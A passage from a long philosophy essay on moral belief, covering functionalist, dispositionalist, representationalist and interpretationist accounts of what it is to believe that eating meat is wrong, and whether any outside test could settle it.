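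A moral version of Karl is harder to imagine. He would have to feel convinced that eating meat is wrong, but never condemn it, avoid it, feel bad about it or draw any conclusion about similar acts. It is unclear what would make this a conviction that eating meat is *wrong* rather than unlucky or disgusting. Smithies assumes that a conviction's content affects how it feels, so that this Karl could tell the difference. Someone who doubts this has little reason to accept the example.

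Functionalists have three replies to the objection about a being that meets the functional definition of guilt but feels nothing. One is that such a being isn't possible. If guilt simply is the state that plays a certain causal role, then anything in that state feels guilty, even if we seem able to imagine otherwise. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that a causal role is all there is to a feeling.

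Another answer is that the being could hold moral beliefs without feelings, since people reason and plan with beliefs they aren't conscious of. Kauppinen could accept this more easily than Prinz, who thinks a person's moral attitudes consist of dispositions to feel emotions such as guilt and anger.

The best reply is to include conscious feelings among the effects that define the belief. Schwitzgebel does this in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, where he compares believing something to being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person fits a stereotype of someone who gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly and so on. Likewise, someone who believes that eating meat is wrong fits a stereotype that includes feelings as well as conduct. The being that feels nothing would lack a large part of it. However, this account doesn't explain the feelings it relies on. Lewis hoped to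 define guilt and judgment together by their causes and effects, but a functionalist who gives this reply has to give up on defining guilt that way.

### The same role on another planet

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". When they say "water is good for you", the belief they express plays the same role in their lives as our belief plays in ours, but it is about a different substance.

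Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the idea to morality in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996). They discuss two populations that use moral words for the same practical purposes but would reach different moral theories if they reflected perfectly. Humans would decide that consequences determine what is right, while the others would decide that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. In this scenario, called Moral Twin Earth, different properties also govern how the two populations use these words, meaning that over time each population's usage tends to track a different property.

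Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a happy lamb and replaces it with another that will be just as happy. An Earthling says that he did nothing wrong, because no happiness was lost. A visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it was wrong, because the lamb's life wasn't his to take. If moral words work like "water", we can argue:

1. When different properties govern the use of a word in two communities, the word refers to different things there.
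2. Different properties govern the use of "wrong" on the two planets, although judgments of wrongness play the same role on both.
3. Beliefs about different things are different beliefs.
4. So the role of a moral judgment doesn't settle which belief it is.

The Earthling and the visitor would then both be right, and they would no more contradict each other than two people describing different liquids.

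Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong. If the planets made contact, people would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Two chemists who disagreed about "water" would stop once they realised they had been studying different liquids, but people from the two planets probably wouldn't stop arguing about the lamb if they learned that different properties govern their use of moral words. Horgan and Timmons also give the example of Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick, who disagreed about whether government spending on welfare is morally permissible. No amount of reflection seemed likely to resolve their disagreement, but it would be odd to conclude that they had been talking about different things.

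If Horgan and Timmons are right, "wrong" doesn't get its meaning in the same way as "water", and the first premise is false. That helps functionalists about moral *belief*, since the two populations seem to share a kind of judgment because it plays the same part in their lives. It makes things harder for Jackson and Pettit, who use a functional definition to identify the property of wrongness itself. Their theory of wrongness could include a complete moral code, but then people with a different code couldn't disagree with us. Or it could include only platitudes, such as that we ought not to do what is wrong, but Horgan and Timmons think these are too weak to single out one property. They conclude that moral words probably don't refer to natural properties.

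Some philosophers would keep the first premise. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who recommend accepting that the two populations don't disagree, however strongly we feel that they do. These critics could add that the Earthling and the visitor still conflict over what to do, since one would let the farmer go ahead and the other would stop him. But this reply uses the practical role of their judgments to explain why they seem to disagree, and a functionalist would emphasise that role anyway.

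Reference still matters to moral belief, because a judgment of wrongness has to be about some act. Suppose the woolly animals on the other planet belong to a different species, although people there call them "lambs" and treat them as we treat ours. Someone there who says "eating lamb is wrong" has a belief with the same role as an Earthling's, but it is about eating a different animal. The role can explain why both are judging an act *wrong*, but their surroundings help determine which act that is.

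### A believer with no past

What a belief is about may also depend on the believer's history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact replica of him. Suppose lightning made a replica of a vegetarian in the same way. The replica refuses bacon, says that eating meat is wrong and feels bad about a burger she seems to remember. But the replica never ate that burger, and she has never encountered an animal or heard an argument about animals.

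Millikan (1996) argues in *On Swampkinds* that such a replica has no thoughts at all. Davidson's replica is disposed to react to Davidson's wife in the right ways, so he may seem able to think about her. But he would react in the same ways to a lookalike, and he wouldn't recognise her in a good enough disguise. To count these as mistakes, we need to know which conditions are normal for recognising people. Millikan thinks this depends on history, because people learn to recognise different things under different conditions. For example, she can tell a beech from an elm at some distance in reasonable light, but finds elms and ash trees harder to tell apart.

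Her argument also concerns error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often hold that a state can't represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it. Millikan thinks natural selection gave human brains the job of forming beliefs, which they can do badly. The replica's brain has no such history, so on her view it has no job and can't make mistakes. If a belief has to be about something and capable of error, and only history makes this possible, then a state's present causes and effects aren't enough to make it a belief.

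Functionalists can respond by including history in the functional role. Their definitions already mention what *typically* causes a moral judgment, and the history of the species is one natural way to specify for whom those causes are typical. Two people who are exactly alike today could then differ in what they believe.

Functionalists can instead insist that the replica has moral beliefs. This is more plausible for her general views than for her thoughts about particular things. If the original vegetarian gave up meat because of a certain lamb, the replica can hardly be thinking of that lamb, since she has had no contact with it. But she can reason about meat and fur, blame people who eat meat and change her mind when given a good argument. After a few months she would also have a past of her own, though not the evolutionary past that Millikan requires. Millikan's argument is therefore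 more convincing about what a belief refers to than about whether the replica disapproves of eating meat.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

In a book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a related problem about mistakes. He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant addition, since all her past answers fit both operations.

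Guardo's *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms* lists three objections that Kripke makes to the obvious answer, that she was already disposed to say 125. First, people are disposed to make mistakes. Second, their dispositions don't cover every possible use of a word. Third, a disposition concerns what someone *will* say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* say.

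Moral words raise the same problem. Imagine a woman who says it is wrong to eat any animal that can suffer, and accepts that crabs can. Whenever she is at the seaside with friends, she says there is nothing wrong with eating crab. She may be misapplying her own idea of wrongness there, or her idea may include an exception for the seaside. Kripke's point about mistakes can then be put as follows:

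1. What the woman means by "wrong" settles which of her uses of the word are mistakes.
2. She is disposed to make some mistakes, and her dispositions alone don't show which of her uses these are.
3. So her dispositions don't settle what she means by "wrong".

If they don't settle what she means, they may not settle what she believes about eating crab either.

A functionalist can reply that some dispositions correct others. If a friend reminds the woman of her principle and she says "you're right, I was making excuses", we have a reason to treat her remark at the seaside as a mistake. A functional definition also takes account of her desires, so it can explain the remark by her wish to fit in with her friends. But she might be just as ready to invent an excuse when reminded. We could ask what she would say if she were calm, well informed and in no hurry, but calm people also make mistakes.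 And if we define good conditions as those in which she applies "wrong" correctly, we assume what we set out to explain.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to determine what a person means from her dispositions. Millikan would look to history for the missing standard. But the problem affects arithmetic as much as ethics, so it doesn't show that moral beliefs are especially hard to define by their role.

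### What a believer ought to do

Kripke's point about what someone should say has a counterpart for belief. Swindlehurst's *The Knowledge Norm of Belief* defines doxastic normativism as the thesis that certain norms are essential to belief, so that no state counts as a belief unless it is subject to them. One commonly proposed norm is that a belief is correct only if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* compares such norms to the rules of a game. Someone who believes something false is still subject to the norm of truth, just as a chess player who moves a rook diagonally is still subject to the rules of chess.

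If normativism is correct, a functional definition may seem to leave out something essential. It describes what the belief that eating meat is wrong tends to do, but not that a person ought to give up the belief if it is false, or ought not to also believe that eating meat is fine. Some philosophers deny that anything is left out. Engel reports in *Belief and Normativity* that they accept a close connection between belief and truth but don't think it involves a norm. In their view, saying that beliefs aim at truth may mean only that to believe something is to believe it is true.

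However, functionalists can accept these norms. Smithies, who opposes functionalism, points out that we still need to explain why the norms apply to beliefs and not to desires. He thinks the explanation is how beliefs feel, while functionalists think it is what beliefs do. Lewis held that people's beliefs and desires work roughly as they rationally should, so a definition based on their usual role already reflects the norms to some extent. Guardo remarks in *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* that neither Kripke nor his followers ever stated Kripke's argument in full. It isn't enough to observe that dispositions are descriptive and meaning is normative, because a descriptive fact about someone might explain why a norm applies to her.

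Non-cognitivists may find a norm of truth awkward if they think that moral judgments don't describe anything. A norm of consistency is easier for them to accept, since plans can also be inconsistent. Smithies includes a practical norm as well: people should act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. This norm doesn't require the unmoved meat-eater to give up meat if she has no desire to avoid wrongdoing. Someone who thinks she ought to give it up anyway needs a further norm, on which people should avoid what they judge wrong regardless of their desires. Such a norm would let us criticise her for ignoring her own judgment without denying that she made it. But we would first need some other way to establish that she judged eating meat wrong.

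### Which objections count against the definition

Block's table machine is a counterexample to behaviourism but not to functionalism, which requires internal causes that the machine lacks. The machine does show a limit on what anyone can learn from outside, since a person who saw only its replies could wrongly conclude that it believes eating meat is wrong.

The objection from feeling threatens the definition, at least if moral belief requires conscious conviction or guilt and these feelings are more than their causes and effects. Twin Earth and the replica threaten any definition that mentions only the believer's current internal state. Functionalists can answer by adding her surroundings and history to the definition, though Moral Twin Earth suggests that her surroundings matter less to whether her judgment is a moral one. Kripke's argument counts against definitions that appeal only to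 a person's dispositions, unless someone can say which of those dispositions lead to mistakes without assuming what she means.

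## Is there always a fact about what someone believes?

Suppose we knew everything the ethicist who teaches Singer's argument would ever say, do and feel about eating meat, and this evidence still conflicted. We couldn't find out whether she believes that eating meat is wrong by gathering more evidence of the same kind. Either some further fact about her settles the question, or it has no yes-or-no answer.

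### Having part of the pattern

Schwitzgebel's examples of people in between believing and not believing include Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent and argues for this sincerely and vehemently. Yet on the first day of term, none of her black students looks bright to her. She is more surprised by a clever comment from a black student than from a white or Asian one, and her grading is biased in the same way. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know this about herself and try to correct it.

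Schwitzgebel takes belief in racial equality to be a pattern of dispositions, and Juliet has a large part of that pattern but lacks another large part. He compares her to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. It is fair to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Someone who wants to describe it accurately will say when it crashes.

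Being in between believing and not believing something is different from being half confident of it. Juliet has no doubts when she argues for equality. A single number would also leave out most of what we want to know, because two people could have the same amount of the pattern but quite different parts of it.

David Hunter would say that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent but is alienated from that belief, as a smoker can be alienated from his craving. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this, because her students and colleagues have to deal with her everyday reactions rather than her arguments. But anyone who rejects a claim as false already lacks part of the pattern for believing it, so he thinks alienated beliefs are always in-between beliefs. He also considers the suggestion, which he attributes to Brie Gertler, that Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that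 they aren't. This is confusing until we explain in which respects she believes each, and that explanation is already the in-between answer.

For a moral example, suppose the ethicist would also vote for stricter farm laws, but she orders whatever she likes, thinks no worse of friends who do the same, and never asks whether the soup has ham in it. Schwitzgebel would presumably answer as he does about himself. He says that his family matters more than his work, but he leaves home early, returns late and thinks about philosophy on holiday. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, "kind of" seems to him the best answer.

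Some gaps in the pattern don't count against a belief. A committed vegetarian who eats some of her grandmother's chicken to avoid hurting her still believes that eating meat is wrong. But if we accepted every excuse, we could attribute any belief to anyone. Schwitzgebel suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution useless. Appetite might excuse one burger. If it excused all the meat the ethicist eats, we could learn nothing about her diet from hearing that she believes eating meat is wrong.

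### Superficialism

*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) distinguishes deep accounts of mental states from superficial ones. A deep account identifies a belief with whatever explains a person's pattern of responses, such as a stored representation. A superficial account identifies the belief with the pattern itself. Schwitzgebel defends a superficial account, but he includes private feelings and the conclusions a person tends to draw in the pattern, as well as outward behaviour.

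To support this view, he imagines that a brain scan finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in the part of Andi's mind where, on a deep account, beliefs are kept. But Andi would guess that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the truth. It seems wrong to say she already believed it. A moral equivalent is a cheerful butcher who has "eating meat is wrong" stored in his brain but would never say, do or feel anything that fits it.

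In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines two people, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They say, feel and infer the same things about the dungarees, but their minds work very differently underneath. We could say that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous and that Jordan "schmelieves" it, but we would then want a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use that word far more often. Schwitzgebel thinks this common state is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

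He doesn't have to accept Block's look-up robot as a full believer, because it has no conscious experience, and he thinks a being without any could at best be a borderline believer. Once we know all of Juliet's dispositions, there is no further yes-or-no fact to discover about what she believes.

### Two beliefs in one person

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, think there is more to discover about what a divided person believes. As Suikkanen explains in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, they hold that such a person can store conflicting beliefs in separate parts of the mind. Juliet might have one belief that she uses in conscious argument and an opposite one that guides her quick reactions. Ordinary inconsistencies make this plausible. For example, David Lewis once believed that a street and a railway line were roughly parallel, and also that one ran north–south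 and the other east–west, but he had never put the two thoughts together.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions need an underlying cause. Just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, they think, a tendency to refuse meat has no effect until a mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a stored representation. They add that representations explain things that dispositions only describe. For example, people sort cards faster when told to pick out spades and clubs than when told to pick out non-diamonds and non-hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that people given the second instruction have a more complicated representation of the task, while a dispositionalist who says they are disposed to be slower only restates the finding.

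Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, replies that a superficialist can accept that stored representations explain the pattern, and need only deny that they are what makes someone a believer. He also argues that if representationalists say a person has the stored representation whenever she has the right dispositions, they are effectively dispositionalists. If they say something more specific about how the mind stores beliefs, they risk being wrong about how the brain works.

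A woman in a supermarket picks up some ham and puts it back. She would agree that eating meat is wrong, that eating pigs is wrong, that buying factory-farmed ham is wrong, and that she shouldn't buy this packet. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists face three problems. They have to say which of these many similar representations caused her to put the ham back. They also have to say which ones she had stored and which she would only work out if asked, and to account for beliefs that change gradually or fall between believing and not believing.

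Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think representationalists can deal with in-between cases better than Schwitzgebel can, because they can distinguish kinds of case that the label "in between" groups together without explaining. Someone who hasn't seen his university friend Konstantin for twenty years may be unable to recall the name but still able to pick it out from a list. He has the belief but has trouble retrieving it. Antonio is certain in church that there is a higher power but doubts it in debates, which suggests that he has two conflicting beliefs. Moore and Botterill treat Juliet as a third kind of case, in which a conscious belief conflicts with information that influences her without her awareness.

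This is an advantage because the explanations suggest different remedies. A reminder should help someone who can't access a belief she holds, but it won't do much for someone who also holds the opposite belief. Moore and Botterill don't insist on a yes or no about Juliet either. They accept that if a representation affects a person only rarely, or affects only one part of her thinking, it may be vague what she believes as a whole. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also expect yes-or-no answers to fail in many cases. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about why Juliet is hard to classify.

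Experiments could help decide whether the ethicist has two stored beliefs. If she does, her responses should fall into two groups, and the responses in each group should appear and disappear together. For example, after watching a film about slaughterhouses she might refuse meat, feel guilty about yesterday's dinner and object to a friend's leather coat, and a week later all three responses might disappear at once. If her responses instead changed one at a time and in no regular combination, the idea of two stored beliefs would explain little, and Schwitzgebel's piecemeal description would fit her better.

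A superficialist could accept the first result and still say that her belief consists in the pattern. But in a reply to a reader of his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel concedes that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind turned out to be perfectly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" for the stored states. His case for superficialism therefore depends partly on what psychologists find.

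### Do beliefs have typical effects?

Moore and Botterill also extend Chisholm's objection to behaviourism, arguing that most beliefs have no characteristic pattern of dispositions. Socrates knew that his cup contained hemlock, but he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether she has a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly disposes people to do anything. A greedy person tends to behave greedily, but Moore and Botterill think a belief is only stored information, which doesn't by itself incline anyone to act.

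Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss their article, but he says how he would treat such variation. Someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous normally won't wear them, but she may put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. He counts her readiness to do this as part of the pattern for the belief. The pattern has no fixed list of items, and ordinary people can recognise new ones as they come up. Owens (2014) avoids the objection by giving up the idea of a separate pattern for each belief. On his view, when we attribute beliefs and desires to someone, we describe her dispositions as a whole.

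Some moral beliefs affect much more of a person's life than others. The belief that eating meat is wrong bears on several decisions a day, and on how people feel about their friends. The belief that Brutus was wrong to kill Caesar has few effects outside conversation. Schwitzgebel's answer faces a problem even for the belief about meat. We can tell that wearing the dungarees fits the belief that they are hideous only by working out what someone with that belief would do, given what else she wants. Moore and Botterill could object that we are deriving the pattern from the belief, so the belief can't consist in the pattern. Schwitzgebel can reply that the items belong together because people regard them as characteristic of the belief. This explains how we group the items, but it doesn't explain why one person tends to have them all.

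### Two interpretations of the same person

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett have a different reason to doubt that there is always one right answer. They think two interpretations might fit a person equally well.

Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a person's words mean and what she believes, knowing neither at the start. He called this radical interpretation. The interpreter can observe which sentences the person accepts and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends both on what it means to her and on what she believes, so the interpreter has to work out both from the same evidence. The problem also comes up between friends. If someone looks at a passing ketch and says "look at that handsome yawl", he may have misidentified the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

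Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the other person is largely consistent and largely right, by the interpreter's own standards. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more charitable to suppose that he uses the word differently. Davidson thought charity was a requirement rather than a courtesy, because unless we assume a person is right about most things, we can't work out what she is talking about, and so can't identify her mistakes either.

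Imagine a woman called Nora, whose conduct supports two readings.

| What Nora says, does and feels | Reading 1: she believes that eating meat is wrong | Reading 2: she believes only that paying for meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says "eating meat is wrong" | She means exactly that | She is speaking loosely, since people who eat meat usually pay for it |
| Never buys meat | She is living by her belief | She is living by her belief |
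| Eats leftover chicken that her flatmate would throw away | She is giving in to temptation | She is doing nothing she thinks wrong |
| Sometimes feels uneasy afterwards | She feels guilty | She is squeamish |
| Asked whether eating leftovers is wrong, sometimes says yes and sometimes no | "No" is an excuse | "Yes" is a slogan she hasn't thought through |

On the first reading, Nora chooses her words well but is weak-willed. On the second, she acts consistently but speaks carelessly. A steady answer about leftovers would favour one reading, but suppose she never settles on an answer, however long she thinks about it.

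Davidson compared equally good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures, and this makes the choice between them look harmless. Dennett thought the differences could be greater. Two interpretations could attribute substantially different beliefs to someone, and even lead to different predictions, without any deeper fact making one of them correct. Each would fail to predict some of the person's behaviour, which would be dismissed as noise. Nora's case seems closer to what Dennett had in mind, because it matters to her friends whether she is weak-willed. If one reading predicted her behaviour much better over the years, they would have good reason to prefer it, but neither has to predict better than the other.

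Charity is also awkward to apply to moral beliefs. An interpreter who thinks that eating meat is wrong would choose the first reading because it makes Nora right about more, and one who objects only to creating demand for meat would choose the second for the same reason. What Nora believes surely doesn't depend on who is interpreting her. The interpreters could agree to look for consistency instead of truth, but that wouldn't settle this case, since each reading already makes sense of most of what she says and does.

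### Questions about moral belief that may have no answer

Suikkanen uses the idea of in-between belief to explain why philosophers still disagree about Michael Smith's three claims: that moral judgments are beliefs, that moral judgments motivate people, and that beliefs alone can't motivate people.

His example is Sarah, who believes that eating meat is wrong. Some of her dispositions are theoretical, such as arguing against meat and using its wrongness as a premise. Others are practical, such as choosing the vegetarian dish and feeling awkward around people who are eating meat. If only the theoretical dispositions made up her belief, the result would resemble externalism, and if only the practical ones did, it would resemble non-cognitivism. If she needed both, it would resemble the view that moral judgments are beliefs that necessarily motivate. Suikkanen argues that none of these answers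 is right:

1. A moral belief consists of a great many small dispositions, some more theoretical and some more practical, and people can have them in any combination.
2. "Believes" is vague. A person with most of the dispositions has the belief and a person with few of them lacks it, but in a wide zone between the two there is no fact of the matter.
3. Amoralists, psychopaths, depressed people and Huckleberry Finn are likely to be in that zone, because they have many of the theoretical dispositions and hardly any of the practical ones, or the reverse.
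4. So there is probably no fact about whether these people hold the moral beliefs in question, and philosophers can't use them to find out whether moral beliefs must motivate.

He thinks the argument also works for functionalists, representationalists and interpretationists, since on all their views a person can partly meet the conditions for believing something.

The third step is the weakest. A word can be vague and still have a strict requirement. "Heavy smoker" is vague, because no exact number of cigarettes separates heavy smokers from other smokers. But a man who has never smoked isn't a borderline heavy smoker, even if he coughs and carries a lighter. An internalist can likewise agree that "believes" is vague and insist that a person with no moral motivation clearly lacks moral beliefs. An externalist can say that the same person clearly has them, because motivation is only a common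 effect of moral belief. Suikkanen can treat the amoralist as a borderline case only by assuming that practical dispositions count for about as much as theoretical ones, and both sides would reject that.

His examples also differ from one another. By the dispositionalist's own rules, depression can excuse a lack of motivation, so a depressed person may fully believe she ought to help. Most participants in the study of Anna and the phones made a similar allowance when a crisis had left Anna listless. Huck has most of the pattern for believing that helping Jim is wrong, rather than half of it. He doesn't turn Jim in, but he feels guilty about helping him and expects to go to hell for it, and Suikkanen classes feelings with the practical dispositions.

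Researchers could test the third step by adding the option "neither is quite right" to the survey's "she believes it" and "she doesn't believe it". If most people chose it for the amoralist but not for the depressed person, Suikkanen would have good evidence that the amoralist is an in-between case. If people still split between a firm yes and a firm no, they would seem to be applying different standards rather than one vague standard.

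Suikkanen also concludes, more sweepingly, that if a moral belief is a bundle of dispositions, it makes no sense to ask whether it is a single belief-like state or a single desire-like one. That may be so, but he accepts that a belief made up of dispositions can still have a content that is true or false. Non-cognitivists would still dispute that the content of a moral belief describes how things are, so their disagreement with cognitivists would continue.

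### Prediction, blame and promises

When someone is in between, we can often replace the question of what she believes with a more specific one. Knowing that Juliet believes in racial equality is enough to predict which side she will take in a debate. If a black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, Schwitzgebel thinks the friend could fairly say that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. A colleague can rely on the ethicist to defend vegetarianism at a conference, and a host can expect her to eat lamb. We can predict her behaviour better from a description of what she does in different circumstances than from a yes or no answer about what she believes.

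Blame is more complicated, because we often judge a person who does what she believes is wrong differently from one who doesn't realise it is. The ethicist fits neither description, but we can still ask whether she has considered the reasons against eating meat, whether they occur to her when she orders, and whether she has tried to stop. Schwitzgebel thinks we should divide praise and criticism in the same way. Juliet deserves credit for assessing the evidence well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions, and we can criticise her for the bias in her grading.

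Someone might try to use a divided state as an excuse. Daniel, the graduate student who preaches equal respect and talks down to waiters, could say that his snobbish reactions are automatic and not his true opinion. Schwitzgebel thinks this is almost exactly backwards, since how Daniel treats people matters more than what he says about them. Saying that he never fully believed in equal respect would be no better an excuse, because he understood the case for it well enough to lecture his uncle about it.

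If avowing a belief commits a person to living up to it, as McGeer and Schwitzgebel think, other people can rely on the avowal. Suppose a man tells his wife that he thinks it is wrong to read other people's messages, and she later catches him reading hers. She can hold him to what he said without first deciding whether he believed it. Unlike a promise, though, his commitment would have ended if he had honestly changed his mind about privacy and told her so.

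People sometimes still need a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a prison governor offers vegetarian meals only to inmates who believe that eating meat is wrong, and one inmate is as divided as the ethicist. Any line she draws will be partly arbitrary, but she can consider the consequences of each mistake. Wrongly refusing a believer, who would then have to go hungry or act against his conscience, is worse than giving a vegetarian meal to someone who doesn't hold the belief.

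## Could an outside test settle what someone believes?

A prison governor who has to decide which inmates really believe that eating meat is wrong might wish for a machine that lit up whenever someone had the belief. To settle every case, the machine would have to be infallible. An infallible test of a belief is an observable mark that is present exactly when the belief is, and that could not come apart from it. In symbols, for a mark M and an act A:

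> □∀S (S has M ↔ S believes that A is wrong)

Here □ means "necessarily", ∀S means "for every person S", and ↔ means "if and only if". Because of "necessarily", a saliva test that had given the right answer about everyone who has ever lived would still be fallible if someone could test positive without having the belief.

### People who never show it

Outward behaviour can't provide such a test. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagines a community of "super-spartans" who, for ideological reasons and with great effort, never wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, having trained themselves not to. They may admit to agony, but only in a pleasant, even voice. He then imagines the "X-world", whose people have kept this up for so long that they no longer admit to pain at all and pretend not to know the word. Privately, one may think that he will scream and disgrace his family if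 the pain goes on for another minute. Putnam concludes that no statement about behaviour follows from the fact that someone is in pain, not even one about what the person will probably do.

For a moral version, imagine a country where everyone thinks that eating meat is wrong but considers it shameful to show moral scruples. They assume that someone is always watching, so they eat whatever meat they are given, praise it and never look guilty. If a visitor asks, they say they see nothing wrong with eating meat, though each of them silently apologises to the animal. The visitor couldn't distinguish them from contented meat eaters by anything they say or do.

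This case is less clear-cut than the original, because belief differs from pain. Putnam points out that nobody can hallucinate a pain. If a person can't tell her situation from one in which she is in pain, then she is in pain. But people can be sincerely wrong about what they believe, so a silent apology doesn't guarantee a moral belief. Someone who thinks that full belief requires living accordingly might say that these people only partly believe that eating meat is wrong, though fear of disgrace is a fairly good excuse for eating it. Either way, their moral attitudes differ from those of contented meat eaters, but their behaviour doesn't show the difference.

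Putnam thinks scientists could still find out whether the X-worlders feel pain. Suppose human brains give off "V-waves", which a simple scheme decodes into people's unspoken thoughts in coherent English. If the X-worlders' V-waves decode into complaints about pain, it would be silly to put this down to chance. Astronomers reason in the same way when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has ever heated cadmium there. V-waves would be an excellent test but not an infallible one, because new evidence could overturn the conclusion. For example, scientists might later detect "W-waves", which only X-worlders emit and which decode into boasts that the V-waves are a hoax.

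### Accompanying a belief or being one

A mark might be what having the belief consists in, or it might only accompany the belief. Both possibilities make it hard to see how anyone could have a test they knew to be infallible:

1. If a mark only accompanies a belief, researchers have to establish its reliability by checking it against people whose beliefs they already know.
2. They identify those people by their words, deeds and feelings. In disputed cases these signs conflict, so the checks don't show that the mark is right about such cases.
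3. If a mark constitutes the belief, it must be the whole pattern of the person's actual and possible responses.
4. No test that anyone could finish covers that whole pattern.
5. So nobody can have a test that they know to be infallible.

To see the difficulty with checking a mark, suppose engineers build two lamps and test them on 500 vegetarians, who condemn eating meat, avoid it and feel guilty if they do it, and on 500 contented meat eaters. Both lamps light up for every vegetarian and for none of the meat eaters. The engineers don't know that the red lamp responds to whatever makes people sincerely condemn an act, and the blue lamp to whatever makes them feel guilty about it.

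| Person | Red lamp | Blue lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | On | On |
| Contented meat eater | Off | Off |
| Unmoved person, who condemns meat and eats it without a qualm | On | Off |
| Lapsed believer, who calls meat innocent and feels guilty | Off | On |

Both lamps are right about all thousand clear cases, but they give opposite results for the other two people. To find out which lamp detects the *belief*, the engineers would already have to know what these two people believe. Testing the lamps on another million vegetarians and contented meat eaters wouldn't help.

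The claim that a belief consists of a person's whole pattern of responses depends on a dispositionalist or broadly functionalist view, and a representationalist would reject it. If the claim is right, no finite test can settle what a woman believes, because the pattern includes how she would answer questions that nobody will think to ask her. Testing her also changes her. Once she has watched a film about slaughterhouses, nobody can find out how she would have reacted to seeing it for the first time ten years later.

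### Thermometers and polio

The history of science suggests that a test can improve on the judgments people used to set it up, contrary to the assumption behind the argument about checking a mark. The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how this happened with temperature. People began with their sense of hot and cold, and trusted early instruments because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted thermometers over their own sensations. If you warm one hand, chill the other and put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the warmed hand and warm to the chilled one, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

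Physicists could choose between thermometers without knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault checked whether instruments of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers matched more closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

Polio is a similar example. Doctors first recognised it by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus that causes it, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam argues that this didn't change the word's meaning, because "polio" had always meant something like "the disease normally responsible for these symptoms". In the same way, "believing that eating meat is wrong" might mean being in the state normally responsible for condemning meat, avoiding it and feeling guilty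 about it. Suppose psychologists found one such state in all the clear cases, and then found it in the unmoved person, along with a depression that blocked its effect on her feelings. They would have good reason to say that she has the belief and that the blue lamp was wrong about her.

This is a good objection because it shows how clear cases can help settle disputed ones. How much it helps depends on whether there is a single state to find. Putnam notes that his kind of definition leaves open whether a disease has one origin or several. If condemnation and guilt come from two states that merely tend to occur together, each lamp accurately detects one of them, and building better lamps won't show which one is the belief.

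Two things first known only to occur together may turn out to be the same thing. In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam rejects an argument that pains are only correlated with brain states, because the same argument would show that light is only correlated with electromagnetic radiation. So a belief might be the same thing as the state a test detects, and a perfect detector of that state would then be infallible. But we would have inferred that the state was the belief because that best explained the evidence, and such an inference can be wrong.

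### A complete scan of the brain

Whether a complete brain scan would avoid these problems depends on what a belief is. A scan of every cell and connection in the brain of the ethicist who condemns meat and eats it would reveal the causes of what the ethicist says, does and feels, but it might not settle what the ethicist believes.

Representationalists would look for a stored representation that means "eating meat is wrong", and they would need to be able to recognise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several forms such representations might take. If they are like sentences, the scan might find one with this meaning. There may be no separate item to find if they are like maps, where moving one mountain changes its distance from everything else, or if they depend on the strengths of connections across a whole network.

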